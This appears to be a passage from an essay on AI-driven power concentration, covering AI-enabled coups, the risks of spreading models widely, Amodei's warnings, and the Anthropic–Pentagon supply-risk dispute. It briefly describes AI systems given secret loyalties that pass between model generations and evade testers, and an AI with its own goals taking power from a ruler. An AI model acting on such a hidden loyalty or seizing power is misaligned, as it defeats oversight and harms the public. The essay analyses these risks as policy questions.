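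Even someone who trusts the present ruler has a practical reason to keep responsibility from justifying more power, because the ruler's successors will inherit that power. Truman wanted control over the bomb partly to restrain its use, but he couldn't choose which presidents would control it after him.

### How AI could concentrate power

Rulers have always needed other people. A dictator, for example, needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could remove this dependence. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. If AI systems did most of the work on projects this large, a small group could carry one out without persuading many people that it was a good idea.

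The profile describes several ways to seize a government with military AI. The armed forces might train their systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law. An attacker might hack many of the systems at once. Or someone might give them a secret loyalty, so that they seemed to work normally while serving one person. A developer's existing models help build its next ones, so a secret loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach military systems. Testers might not find it, especially if the developer had much better AI than they did.

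Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined the same danger in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They add that a few people might have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking and designing weapons. They want developers and governments to agree that AI systems must not help with coups, to check models for secret loyalties, and to give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems.

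Someone who staged a coup with AI would have to trust the AI, since few people would be left to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, the new ruler could lose power to it almost immediately. Preventing coups therefore overlaps with keeping control of AI.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who pay taxes and do the work. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the work, that reason would weaken, though elections might continue. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

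Size alone doesn't make a company dangerous. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that large firms can provide reliable services and make good tools widely available. He thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when they need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how it makes decisions, and can't get those decisions reviewed. A company that runs a government's benefits system might meet all these conditions, while one that sells most of the world's video games meets few of them.

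None of this is certain. 80,000 Hours accepts that rivals might catch up with the leading developer, or that competition might give everyone access to good AI. The experts in the Delphi study still put power centralization among the most severe AI risks.

### The danger of spreading AI widely

Giving everyone powerful AI is one way to prevent a few people from controlling it, but hundreds of people could then each cause a disaster, as with Torres's doomsday button. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues against this approach in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. By mid-2025, Anthropic's tests suggested that AI might already be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. As evidence that other defences are weak, Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence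 of the 1918 flu.

Developers can add filters that block dangerous answers. On some of Anthropic's models, these filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model, so a rival could save money by leaving them out. If anyone could download the strongest models, users could remove the safeguards themselves.

Amodei concedes that most people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for a project that takes months. He thinks this is flimsy protection, because only one capable person has to try.

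However, a society can spread control over a technology without spreading the technology itself. A single laboratory could hold a model that can design viruses, while a regulator, a court and an independent board could each forbid it to use the model. Forethought's proposal to give several bodies access to the strongest systems is similar. Having many vetoes helps prevent dangerous uses but makes it hard to act quickly, as the Security Council has often shown. If the laboratory needed the model to design a vaccine during an epidemic, the three bodies would need a fast procedure agreed on beforehand.

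### Warnings from those who gain

Amodei also warns about groups that might use AI to seize power. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI and then undemocratic countries with large data centres. He ranks AI companies fourth, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to build up private stocks of military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

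Amodei's main remedy, though, is for democracies to stay ahead in AI. He wants the United States to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China, and he supports giving AI to the armed forces of democracies. This looks much like the argument from duty to authority. Autocrats with powerful AI would be terrible, so democracies, and the companies that supply them, must have more of it. Amodei sees the danger. He compares well-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it, and he wants absolute bans on using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda.

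In February 2026 Amodei told an interviewer that he was uncomfortable with how much power was becoming concentrated in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that he also denied that the warnings were marketing. Chance may explain why he leads such a company, but it doesn't explain the concentration of power, because the companies chose to raise the money and buy the chips.

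Quartz described Dario Amodei's essay on AI as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, notes that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win business customers. That undermines Amodei's claim that warning about risks is against the company's commercial interest.

But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, so it is more useful to ask whom each of his proposals would restrain. A law requiring developers to disclose more about their safety work would restrain Anthropic along with everyone else, while a ban on selling chips to China would mostly restrain Anthropic's competitors. The ban might still be the right policy, but people with nothing to gain from it should check the case for it.

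Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This wouldn't reduce their control over Anthropic, and large donors also have power because they choose what to fund. If the promises he suggests for companies were voluntary, companies could drop them, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon reached the courts, and each side claimed that its responsibilities gave it the right to decide. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

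In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude created a significant supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

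There is a good case for Anthropic's refusal. On Wood's conditions, a company closely connected to a serious threat should use its leverage, and Anthropic made the model and was selling it to the department. Amodei's essay adds that if a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, no soldier would be left to refuse an unlawful order. A supplier's refusal could partly replace the soldier's. The government might answer that the law already forbids unlawful surveillance, but Amodei thinks the law has gaps. For example, he says the Constitution would probably allow the government to record conversations in public places on a massive scale, and AI could now sort through them all.

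The government has a good case too. The president and Congress are elected, unlike Anthropic's leaders. If every supplier could decide which lawful operations its products may support, companies would be making defence policy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that armed forces can't plan properly if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Commanders also need to know that a system will work during a battle.

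Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside a parallel designation that the department had made under a different law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the government in the press.

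The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the armed forces during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a security risk, and held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility.

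In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

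The appeals court decided only whether Hegseth had acted within the law, not the wider question of who ought to control military AI. On that question, both sides are partly right. A company is entitled to refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. The government is still free to buy from someone else, and it is entitled to stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. But the designation went further by restricting what other contractors could buy. If a government can do that to any supplier that refuses a request, few suppliers will refuse.

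### Tests for a claim to power

Claims like Hegseth's and Anthropic's will probably become more common as AI improves. Five tests can help to judge them.

The first is consent. The people subject to a power should have agreed to it, directly or through representatives they can replace. In an emergency there may be no time to ask them, so they should decide beforehand who may do what.

The power should also have limits. The Roman Republic let a dictator hold office for at most six months, usually to deal with one emergency. This worked for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar later had himself made dictator for life. A modern law could name the danger, list the permitted measures and expire unless the legislature renewed it.

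The third test is outside review. Someone who doesn't depend on the powerful agent should be able to see its evidence and overrule its decisions. A court that can read the evidence but always defers to the government is a weaker check than it seems.

Fourth, people should be able to take the power back. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration partly by whether others can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This test matters most, because people can correct a mistake about the other four only while they can still take the power away. AI also makes this test the hardest to pass. A government could cancel a company's special licence after five years, but by then it might depend on that company's systems to run its courts and army.

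The last test is whether the agent would give the power up. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so states can do this. One can also test an agent's willingness in advance. Suppose a developer says that only one company should train the most powerful models, and offers to be that company because it is so careful. Others should ask whether it would support the same rule if an equally careful rival got the licence. If not, it probably cares about more than safety.

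The tests give mixed results for both sides of the Pentagon dispute.

| Test | The Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier | Anthropic's power to set terms of use |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Congress granted it, and voters can replace Congress | Customers accept the terms by contract, but the public has no say |
| Limits | The law covers supply chain risks, but the appeals court read it broadly | The terms prohibited two military uses, but Anthropic can change what it offers |
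| Outside review | Courts can review it, though the majority largely deferred to the Secretary | Courts can interpret the contract, but no public body approves the terms |
| Reversibility | A later Secretary could remove the label, though some lost customers might not return | The department can switch to another developer |
| Willingness to give it up | The government rejected any restrictions on use | Anthropic relaxed its terms but kept the two prohibitions |

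The Pentagon does better on consent and Anthropic on reversibility, but Anthropic's advantage depends on its having competitors. If it became the only company able to supply a system the armed forces needed, its terms would amount to a veto over defence policy, and the government would have a much stronger case for overriding them.
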